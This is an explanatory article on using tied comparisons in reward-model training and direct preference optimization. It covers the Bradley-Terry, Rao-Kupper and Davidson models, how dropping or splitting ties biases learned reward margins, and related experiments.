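# Using ties in reward-model training and direct preference optimization for language models

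## How do language models learn from comparisons, and what is the problem with ties?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. This stage comes late, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers. Comparisons add information about which of two passable answers people prefer. They also often take less effort to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

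A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a judge's verdict. The judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic score. The answers form a clear pair if the judge picks a winner, and a tied pair if the judge finds them equally good or sees no clear winner. Tied pairs are common, but the statistical model behind most preference training has no outcome for them. The usual practice is to discard them. Since late 2024, several research groups have tried to keep them by adding the tie as a third outcome.

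### Rewards from comparisons

The statistical model in question is the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and derives the chance of winning from the rewards of the two answers:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

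Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$, $d$ is the reward margin, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first answer wins 50% of the time at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 95% at a margin of 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

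The probability of each verdict depends only on the gap $d$ between the two answers' rewards, so adding 10 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change these probabilities. The probabilities of the two possible verdicts, $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(-d)$, always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie.

Nobody observes the rewards directly, so developers estimate them with a reward model. This is a neural network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a clear pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, its loss is

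$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers the average of this over the dataset. The loss is a negative log-likelihood: it is small when the rewards made the observed verdict probable and large when they made it improbable. It comes to 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3, and 3.05 when the winner trails by 3. It never quite reaches zero, so a wider margin in the winner's favour always lowers it a little more.

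### From a reward to direct preference optimization

A reward model only scores answers. The next step is to change the language model so that it gives answers with higher scores. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability with which it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model from which preference training starts, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is to make the following as large as possible:

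$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for leaving the starting point. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's; it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty at all. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has learned from, and a policy free to chase the reward could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

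The older way to pursue this objective is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy. This works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the sampling and the separate reward model, and its derivation takes only a few lines.

Take a single prompt and define a new policy that reweights the reference policy by the reward:

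$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ is there to make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes the objective.

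In this formula, a smaller $\beta$ makes the best policy favor higher-reward answers more strongly. If one answer has a reward one unit higher than another's, the best policy multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

DPO uses the equation for $r$ in reverse, to get a reward from a policy. Any policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, is the best policy for some reward. That reward, called the implicit reward, is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Leaving the prompt term aside, an answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was at the start.

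The prompt term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, looks like an obstacle, since computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the same term appears in both rewards and vanishes when one subtracts them. With the policy's two probabilities grouped together, and likewise the reference policy's, the reward margin is

$$d_\theta = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

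and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this margin in it, $-\log \sigma(d_\theta)$. Computing it takes four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. It acts through the reference policy inside the margin, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

The derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model only in its last step, where the margin goes into $\sigma$. The earlier steps follow from "reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence" and don't depend on how judges choose. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) state this explicitly in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Rafailov and colleagues had already shown it in an appendix to the original DPO paper, where they repeat the derivation with the Plackett-Luce model, which covers rankings of several answers, and $Z(x)$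 cancels again. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) note in *TODO* that a replacement for Bradley-Terry must depend on the two rewards only through their difference. Two models from statistics that give ties a probability, the Rao-Kupper model of 1967 and the Davidson model of 1970, meet this condition.

### What happens to a tied pair

Guo and colleagues reproduce an example from a popular training set, the binarized version of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks about the professional activity of Ninette de Valois. Both answers say that she was a dancer and choreographer and founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4, acting as judge, gave each 8.5. The dataset's format still requires a winner, and the "preferred" answer is the one that ends with a line stating 95% confidence.

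To see what DPO does with such a pair, consider the direction in which one training step moves the policy:

$$\beta\, \sigma(-d_\theta)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the weight $\sigma(-d_\theta)$ in front of it sets the size of the change. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are the same, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 1/2 for every pair in the dataset. The two accounts of de Valois's career get the same initial weight as a pair in which one answer is right and the other is nonsense, and training makes one of the two equally good accounts more likely and the other less likely.

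The push weakens as the margin grows but never reverses, because its weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3 but stays positive. For a tied pair the right margin is zero, which is where training began, yet the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A reward model has the same problem because its loss has the same shape. There the mistake affects the scores first, whereas in DPO an error in a pair's direction becomes "a direct gradient on the policy" (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026, *PLC-DPO*).

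How much harm this does depends on how the winners of tied pairs were chosen. If they were chosen at random, the pushes from different pairs would point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving mostly noise. But Cho and colleagues list length and confident wording among the superficial cues that distort preference labels. If such cues tend to decide the close cases, the pushes add up, and a policy could learn to append confidence statements from many pairs like the one above.

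Tied pairs are common enough to matter. Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and in 12.1% of the binarized version. In a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, people declared a tie in 29.4% of cases.

Datasets without a tie option also contain near-ties, but these are not labelled as ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples from HH-RLHF, a human-preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, on which other researchers had trained ten reward models. One prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask the user what kind of running or programme they have in mind. The average margin between the two answers across the ten models was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The models in effect did not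 consistently favour either answer, though the dataset labels one as better.

### Four ways to treat a tied pair

The simplest way to handle a tie is to drop it. Meta did this with pairs of similar answers when training Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators graded each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta used only pairs from the top two levels for reward modelling and DPO. *ResponseRank* (2025) also drops ties, in both training and evaluation, in its experiments on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair, although ties make up 26.32% of the judgements.

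Dropping ties avoids mistakenly pushing the two responses' rewards apart, which is a sound reason to do it in ordinary DPO. But it also discards information that someone has already paid for. A verdict of "equally good" indicates that the margin between the rewards is close to zero, which is as much a fact about the rewards as a win is. Rao and Kupper raised this objection to models without ties in 1967, and Chen and colleagues start from it.

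A developer can also handle a tie by picking a winner at random. Few would choose this deliberately, but it may happen whenever the judge's form has no option for a tie. Liu and colleagues base their analysis on the assumption that a judge who sees no difference but has to choose picks each answer with equal probability. This convenient assumption would fail if judges were biased towards longer or more confident answers.

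Counting the tie as half a win for each side removes the coin toss. The loss on the pair becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. On average this equals the loss from a random winner, but no individual pair gets a false direction. The treatment is older than preference training for chatbots. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. Equally good clips entered the dataset with half the weight on each side; incomparable ones stayed out. In a footnote they remark that ties still carry significant information as long as they are not too common. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024), also on reinforcement learning from comparisons of behaviour, uses the same coding, with 0.5 for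 equal preference.

Counting a tie as half a win for each answer still leaves the model with only two outcomes. At a margin of zero, Bradley-Terry predicts that judges will split evenly between the answers. It cannot represent the case where every judge calls a tie. Liu and colleagues prove that splitting ties, whether at random or in halves, also shrinks the margins a reward model learns if judges really do see some pairs as tied.

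The remaining way to handle ties is to give them their own probability. A comparison then has three possible outcomes, and a tied pair contributes the logarithm of its tie probability to the loss. Three groups proposed this for language models within about two months. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, added both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson model to DPO in September 2024. Liu and colleagues followed in October with the Rao-Kupper model, mainly to correct what reward models learn. In November, Guo and colleagues published Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO), which also builds on Rao and Kupper.

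## How do the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models give a tie its own probability?

Statisticians had to decide what to do with ties long before language models existed. In a consumer test, a taster may find two samples equally good. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that whether to keep such ties depends on the purpose of the test. Hemelrijk proved in 1952 that leaving them out gives the most powerful test of whether tasters prefer one product to the other. But ties matter for estimating each product's market share, because people with no preference are part of the market too. A reward model likewise has to estimate how much two answers differ in quality, as well as which is better.

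*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the classical tie models to Glenn and David, who added a threshold to an older comparison model in 1960. Rao and Kupper later added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model, while Davidson modeled ties differently.

For a pair with reward margin $d$, let $W$ be the probability that the first answer wins, $L$ the probability that it loses and $T$ the probability of a tie, so that $W + L + T = 1$. Both models compute all three from $d$ and a single tie parameter $\nu$.

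### Rao and Kupper: a threshold of perception

The Bradley-Terry model can describe a judge with imperfect perception. Suppose the judge sees a noisy version of the margin, $d + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal. If the judge picks the first answer whenever the perceived margin is above zero, that answer wins with probability $\sigma(d)$, the Bradley-Terry formula. This judge always has a preference, however small the perceived margin.

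Rao and Kupper thought that real judges were different. In a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, they write that some judges have no real preference to express because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough". They therefore introduced a threshold $\alpha$. The judge picks the first answer if the perceived difference is above $\alpha$, picks the second if it is below $-\alpha$, and declares a tie in between. This gives

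$$W = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad L = \sigma(-d - \alpha), \qquad T = 1 - W - L = \sigma(d + \alpha) - \sigma(d - \alpha)$$

The win curve is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted right by $\alpha$, so the first answer needs a margin of $\alpha$ for an even chance of winning. When $\alpha = 0$, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Guo and colleagues write the tie probability as the area of a strip of width $2\alpha$ under the bell curve of the error. When the margin $d$ is 0, the strip lies under the peak, where it covers the most area. As the margin grows in either direction, the strip moves into a tail and ties become rare. The cut-offs at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ in effect make the verdict a three-grade rating scale.

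The tie parameter is $\nu = e^{\alpha}$. In terms of $\nu$, the win and loss probabilities are

$$W = \frac{e^d}{e^d + \nu}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1 + \nu e^d}$$

and subtracting both from 1 leaves

$$T = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\, e^d}{(e^d + \nu)(1 + \nu e^d)} = (\nu^2 - 1)\, W L$$

So the probability of a tie is a constant times the product of the two win probabilities, and much of the model's behavior in training follows from this.

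In the derivation above, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\alpha$ is the size that a perceived difference must reach before the judge acts on it. Bradley accordingly links this threshold to the judge's ability to discriminate. Guo and colleagues instead interpret $\alpha$ as the uncertainty and noise in the rewards, which come from inconsistent annotators or from language models acting as judges. That seems slightly off, because a judge can be very noisy and still never call a tie, for example when the form has no option for one.

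### Davidson: an axiom and a geometric mean

Davidson began with Luce's choice axiom, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It implies that people choose an item from a set with probability equal to the item's strength divided by the total strength of the set. If three items have strengths 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the weakest item is removed, the other two have probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. The ratio between those two is 3 to 2 whatever other items are in the set. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, Luce's formula for two items is the Bradley-Terry model.

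An answer with reward $r$ has strength $e^r$, so the ratio of two answers' strengths is $e^d$, where $d$ is the difference between their rewards. Davidson required the ratio of win probability to loss probability, $W/L$, to still equal $e^d$ when judges may call a tie.

The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. Dividing its win probability by its loss probability gives

$$\frac{W}{L} = e^d \cdot \frac{1 + \nu e^d}{e^d + \nu}$$

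which equals $e^d$ only if $d = 0$ or $\nu = 1$. With $\nu = 3$ and a margin of 2, the first answer is 16.5 times as likely to win as to lose, where the axiom requires 7.4. The reason is that the threshold does not take wins from the two answers in equal proportion. Compared with Bradley-Terry at the same margin, it turns 19% of the stronger answer's wins into ties, and 64% of the weaker answer's.

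Davidson's other requirement concerns the tie itself. Its probability should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, that is, to the square root of their product:

$$T = 2\nu \sqrt{W L}$$

These two requirements determine the whole model. Since $L = e^{-d}\, W$, the square root equals $e^{-d/2}\, W$, and the three probabilities add up to 1 only if

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad L = e^{-d}\, W, \qquad T = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\, W$$

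With $\nu = 0$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues follow the convention of writing the tie coefficient as $2\nu$. Davidson's original formula and much of the statistical literature use a single letter for the whole coefficient, so their tie parameters are twice as large.

The geometric mean makes a tie less likely as the answers move apart in strength. If the tie probability were instead proportional to the ordinary average, $(W + L)/2$, it would be the same for every pair, however unequal the answers. Firth and colleagues also note that the geometric mean of two strengths is in the same units as the strengths. Multiplying every strength by ten therefore changes none of the probabilities, and $\nu$ is a pure number.

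Because of the axiom, Davidson's model splits neatly into two steps, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* accordingly describes it as "gated". The judge first decides whether to call a tie, with a probability that depends only on the size of the margin:

$$T = \frac{\nu}{\nu + \cosh(d/2)}, \qquad \cosh(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{z} + e^{-z}\right)$$

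If the judge does not call a tie, the first answer wins with probability $\sigma(d)$, as in Bradley-Terry. At a margin of 2 with $\nu = 1$, 39% of the wins each answer would have under Bradley-Terry become ties.

### The two models side by side

The next table compares Rao-Kupper at $\nu = 3$ with Davidson at $\nu = 1$. With these values, both models give a tie a probability of 1/2 when the answers are equally good.

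| Margin $d$ | Rao-Kupper: win | tie | loss | Davidson: win | tie | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.776 | 0.210 | 0.014 |

The probabilities at $d = 2$ satisfy both identities, up to rounding. The Rao-Kupper tie probability is $8 \times 0.711 \times 0.043$, and the Davidson tie probability is $2\sqrt{0.534 \times 0.072}$.

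As the margin $d$ between two answers grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model, roughly like $e^{-d/2}$ for large margins. In the Rao-Kupper model it falls like $e^{-d}$, as fast as the probability that the weaker answer wins, so a tie at $\nu = 3$ is never more than 8 times as likely as a win for the weaker answer. In Davidson's model this ratio is $2\nu e^{d/2}$, which has no upper limit and is 14.8 at $\nu = 1$ and a margin of 4. Judgements on very unequal pairs could therefore help show which model fits a given group of judges better.

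With $\nu = 1$, Davidson's model has a simple interpretation. The denominator of the win probability becomes a perfect square, and

$$W = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad T = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2), \qquad L = \sigma(-d/2)^2$$

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each at half the margin. An answer that wins both comparisons wins the pair, and a split result is a tie. Edwards (2025) derives this equivalence in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, a paper about chess results, and considers it a natural fit for games in which a draw scores half a point. It would also suit a judge who looks at a pair twice and calls a tie when the two impressions disagree, provided the two looks are independent.

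Much of the large difference between the models in the table comes from holding $d$ fixed. Estimating both the margin and the tie parameter from data can give the two models the same frequencies but different margins. In one of Edwards's examples, a player wins 32 games, draws 32 and loses 8. Davidson's model reproduces these frequencies exactly with a margin of 1.39 and $\nu = 1$, and the Rao-Kupper model does so with a margin of 0.93 and $\nu = 3.16$. Reward margins from the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

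This may partly explain why Bradley found that the two models gave "very similar results" in applications and thought the choice between them was a matter of intuitive appeal. Bradley was writing about consumer tests, where analysts estimate the tie parameter. The results may not be as similar for language models if developers fix the parameter in advance and training produces large margins.

### How much does a tie count?

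Training uses the logarithms of these probabilities, and the two identities then become sums:

$$\text{Rao-Kupper:} \quad \log T = \log W + \log L + \log(\nu^2 - 1)$$

$$\text{Davidson:} \quad \log T = \tfrac{1}{2} \log W + \tfrac{1}{2} \log L + \log 2\nu$$

If $\nu$ is fixed, the last term in each line is a constant and doesn't affect the rewards. A Rao-Kupper tie then has the same effect on the rewards as two clear pairs, one won by each answer. A Davidson tie counts as half a win for each answer.

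The title of *1 draw=1 win + 1 loss (always!)*, a TalkChess forum thread about the rating program BayesElo, describes the Rao-Kupper rule. A participant in the thread notes that in Davidson's model, it takes two draws to equal a win and a loss.

Half wins in the Davidson model still differ from half wins in the Bradley-Terry model, because Davidson's $W$ and $L$ sum to less than 1, with the remainder going to ties. At equal quality and $\nu = 1$, $W$ and $L$ are each 25%, compared with 50% in the Bradley-Terry model.

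Because Davidson's model counts a tie as half a win, it ranks the players in some tournaments by strength in exactly the order of their points. Firth and colleagues explain that this holds, whatever the tie parameter, when every player meets every other player equally often and a win earns two points and a tie one. The Rao-Kupper model does not always produce the same order, an objection that Davidson raised, according to Edwards. The orders can differ because two ties earn as many points as a win and a loss but carry twice the weight in the Rao-Kupper model.

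The Davidson-Luce model, from Firth and colleagues, extends Davidson's model to comparisons of three or more items. The probability of a tie for first place is proportional to the geometric mean of the tied items' strengths, and a three-way tie counts as a third of a win for each item.

H. A. David, who wrote a standard book on paired comparisons, questioned the property that Davidson took from Luce. If $W/L = e^d$ and the data cover only two players, the estimated margin depends only on their wins and losses. In the example above, 32 wins and 8 losses give a strength ratio of 4, and the 32 draws affect only the estimate of $\nu$. With 100 draws, the ratio would still be 4. Yet most people would consider two players who nearly always draw to be closely matched. Edwards agrees with David, and adds that a player with 48 wins and 24 losses has the same score as the one with 32 wins, 32 draws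 and 8 losses, but an estimated strength ratio of only 2.

The objection is much weaker when $\nu$ is fixed, as it was in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If $\nu = 1$ and a pair has 32 wins and 8 losses, increasing the number of draws from 32 to 100 lowers the margin from 1.39 to 0.69, because the extra ties cannot change $\nu$ and instead pull the two strengths together. Something similar happens when $\nu$ is estimated from thousands of pairs, because extra ties on one pair barely change it. Edwards's own remedy is to estimate the strengths first, counting a draw as half a win, and only then estimate how prone the players are to draw.

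### What does the tie parameter mean?

The tie parameter is easiest to understand for two equally good answers. At $d = 0$, the probability of a tie is

$$T_{\text{RK}} = \frac{\nu - 1}{\nu + 1}, \qquad T_{\text{D}} = \frac{\nu}{1 + \nu}$$

The same value of $\nu$ therefore means different things in the two models. Ties have zero probability at $\nu = 1$ in Rao-Kupper and at $\nu = 0$ in Davidson. To give equally good responses the same tie probability in both models, the Rao-Kupper parameter must be 1 plus twice the Davidson parameter. If judges call a tie on 20% of pairs of equally good responses, the parameter is 1.5 in Rao-Kupper and 0.25 in Davidson. At 80%, the values are 9 and 4.

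Neither formula gives the share of ties in a whole dataset. That share is lower than the tie rate among equally good answers, because most datasets contain many pairs with a real gap in quality, and those pairs tie less often. If 30% of all pairs are ties, the rate among equally good pairs must be higher than 30%, but how much higher depends on how the quality gaps are distributed.

Both models also use a single tie parameter for every level of quality. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) lists this among the main limitations of the classical models. If the scores of two excellent answers differ by 1, and so do the scores of two terrible ones, both models give the two pairs the same chance of a tie. Judges may well treat the pairs differently, for instance by dismissing two bad answers as equally useless without looking for the better one.

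A model could let the tie probability depend on the sum of the two rewards as well as their difference. This would cause a problem in DPO, because the unknown prompt term does not cancel from the sum. A separate reward model would avoid this problem because it computes both rewards directly.

The basic forms of both models also leave out the order in which a judge sees the answers. Davidson and Beaver added an order effect in 1977 to account for judges who tend to favour whichever item comes first.

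*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applied the basic Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to votes from Chatbot Arena and found that they needed further adaptation for that dataset. Ranking chatbots is somewhat different from training a reward model or using DPO, because each chatbot has a single strength across all prompts, whereas a reward model or DPO assigns a separate reward to every answer.

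## What does a reward model learn when ties are dropped, split at random or modelled?

Judges must name a winner in some datasets, such as HH-RLHF, even when they see a pair as tied. Liu, Ge and Zhu analysed an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on verdicts collected this way. They calculated how far the learned reward margins differ from the true ones, and ran experiments to see whether the Rao-Kupper likelihood does better.

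### Forced choices shrink the margins

The analysis assumes that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with tie parameter $\nu$ (the paper writes $\theta$). Judges first choose between a win for either answer and a tie. They then go back to the tied pairs and pick a winner in each by, in effect, tossing a coin. With $W$, $L$ and $T$ again standing for the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie, the first answer wins in the finished dataset with probability

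$$q = W + \tfrac{1}{2} T$$

Theorem 4.2 in the paper shows that a Bradley-Terry model fits such data best, in expected log-likelihood, when its own win probability equals $q$ on every pair, that is, when $\sigma(\hat d) = q$, where $\hat d$ is the learned margin. The proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that, for any other reward with win probability $p$, the expected value of $\log(p/q)$ is at most the log of the expected value of $p/q$, which is $\log 1 = 0$. The theorem concerns expected values, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove the error.

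Theorem 4.3 solves for $\hat d$. Since $\sigma(\hat d)/\sigma(-\hat d) = e^{\hat d}$, it is enough to divide the first answer's win probability by the second's. After inserting the Rao-Kupper formulas and cancelling the common denominator, this gives

$$e^{\hat d} = \frac{W + T/2}{L + T/2} = e^{d} \cdot \frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)\, e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu\, e^{-d}}$$

and taking logarithms,

$$\hat d = d + \log \frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)\, e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu\, e^{-d}}$$

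The last term is the bias. It is zero at $d = 0$ and otherwise has the opposite sign to $d$, so the learned margin is always too small. As the margin grows, the size of the bias approaches but never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$ ($\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$ in the paper's notation). This limit is 0.22 at $\nu = 2$, 0.51 at $\nu = 3$ and 0.96 at $\nu = 5$.

To argue that this matters in practice, Liu, Ge and Zhu use ten reward models that other researchers had trained on HH-RLHF. The average margin across those models is between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs, and a bias near 1 would be a large part of that. But $\nu = 5$ is a high value, since it means that judges call a tie on two thirds of equally good pairs. Even then, the bias is near 1 only when the true margin is large. At a true margin of 1, it is 0.42.

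Theorem 4.2 also assumes that some reward function can match $q$ on every pair. This assumption generally fails when a prompt has three answers. If their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and $\nu = 3$, matching $q$ requires a learned margin of 0.77 for each neighbouring pair and 1.61 for the outer pair, but the outer margin must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.54. The mismatch is small here, so the formula is still a good approximation.

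### Dropping ties can stretch them

The two theorems do not cover the more common practice of dropping ties, but its effect follows from the formulas. The calculations below are not from the paper. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on decisive verdicts learns the margin $\hat d = \log(W/L)$. For Davidson judges, this equals $d$. For Rao-Kupper judges, it is larger than $d$ when $d$ is positive, because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker answer's wins into ties.

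The next table gives the margin that a Bradley-Terry model learns when judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ or the Davidson model with $\nu = 1$. At these values, judges declare a tie for half of all pairs of equally good responses.

| True margin | Rao-Kupper judges: drop ties | split ties | Davidson judges: drop ties | split ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
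| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 3.51 | 4 | 2 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the reward margins if judges call a tie when the difference is too small for them to perceive, but does not change them if judges behave as Davidson assumed.

The effect on small margins depends on $t$, the share of equally good pairs on which judges call a tie. If judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties multiplies the margin by about $1 + t$, and splitting them at random multiplies it by about $1 - t^2$. If they follow the Davidson model, the factors are 1 and $1 - t$. When $t$ is 20%, dropping Rao-Kupper ties inflates small margins by about 20%, while splitting them shrinks small margins by only about 4%. The bias that Liu, Ge and Zhu describe is serious only if ties are very common among equally good answers. A developer who accepts the Rao-Kupper model has more reason to worry about dropping ties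 than about splitting them.

Modelling the ties recovers the true margin if the developer picks the right model and tie parameter. Fitting Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ to judgments that follow the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ estimates a true margin of 1 as 1.54, slightly worse than dropping the ties. Fitting the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ to judgments that follow Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ gives 0.66.

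Much of the distortion in the margins is a change of scale. Halving every margin has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$, so a developer who tries several values of $\beta$ may compensate without noticing. Random splits with Davidson judges at $\nu = 1$ halve every margin, so they change only the scale. With Rao-Kupper judges, random splits multiply margins by a factor that varies from 0.75 for very small margins to 0.88 at a margin of 4. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* likewise notes that counting ties as half wins can work well for estimating teams' strengths, though less so for estimating probabilities. A single $\beta$ could not correct all the margins if judges call ties more readily on some kinds of prompt than on others, because each kind would then have its own scale.

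Dropping ties also loses information, even with Davidson judges. Fisher information is the usual measure of how precisely a set of judgements determines a quantity. If each judgement carries twice the information, half as many give the same precision. If $\nu$ is known to be 1, dropping Davidson ties loses 11% of the information about a margin of 1 and 35% about a margin of 2. Dropping Rao-Kupper ties at $\nu = 3$ loses 35% and 70% respectively, even if the analyst corrects for the stretched margins. The loss is zero only when the margin is exactly zero, because the decisive verdicts are already balanced and a tie would not move the estimate in either direction. These figures assume many judgements on similar pairs. A reward model often has a single judgement per pair, and dropping a tied pair also removes two answers from its training data.

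### A correction for data without tie labels

Most preference datasets have no tie labels, so Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction that doesn't need them. At each training step, the algorithm treats the reward model's current margin as the biased $\hat d$ and solves the bias formula numerically for the true margin. It then subtracts the corresponding bias from the current margin and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The developer has to guess $\nu$ because there are no ties to estimate it from.

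The method is related to the adaptive margin that Meta used to train Llama 2's reward models, where the loss pushes the winner's reward above the loser's by some minimum amount. Its DPO version is a variant of DPO with an offset, which replaces $-\log\sigma(d)$ with $-\log\sigma(d - \text{offset})$. In this variant, the offset depends on the current margin $d$.

The minus sign in the printed algorithm seems to be a mistake. Training pushes the number inside $\sigma$ towards the biased value, which is the true margin $d$ plus the bias. The reward model therefore learns $d$ only if that number is the model's margin plus the bias. With a minus sign, training shrinks the margin twice. At $\nu = 3$, a true margin of 1 comes out as 0.58, compared with 0.77 with no correction. The plus sign also fits the comparison with an adaptive margin. The bias is negative when the winner is ahead, so adding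 it means the model needs a larger margin to reach the same loss.

With the plus sign there is no equation to solve, either. The margin plus its bias is the number whose logistic function is $W + T/2$, so the corrected loss is simply

$$-\log\big(W + \tfrac{1}{2} T\big)$$

with $W$ and $T$ computed from the model's own margin. This is the likelihood of a forced choice: the recorded winner either won outright or won the coin toss.

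### What the experiments found

Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested the theory on artificial data. They generated a random reward function, labelled pairs according to the Rao-Kupper model, and trained two copies of the same neural network. They trained one on the data with ties, using the Rao-Kupper likelihood, and the other with Bradley-Terry after replacing each tie with a randomly chosen winner. They then measured the average distance between the learned and the true margins. The Bradley-Terry network's error was larger by 0.021 at $\nu = 2$, 0.024 at $\nu = 5$ and 0.035 at $\nu = 10$.

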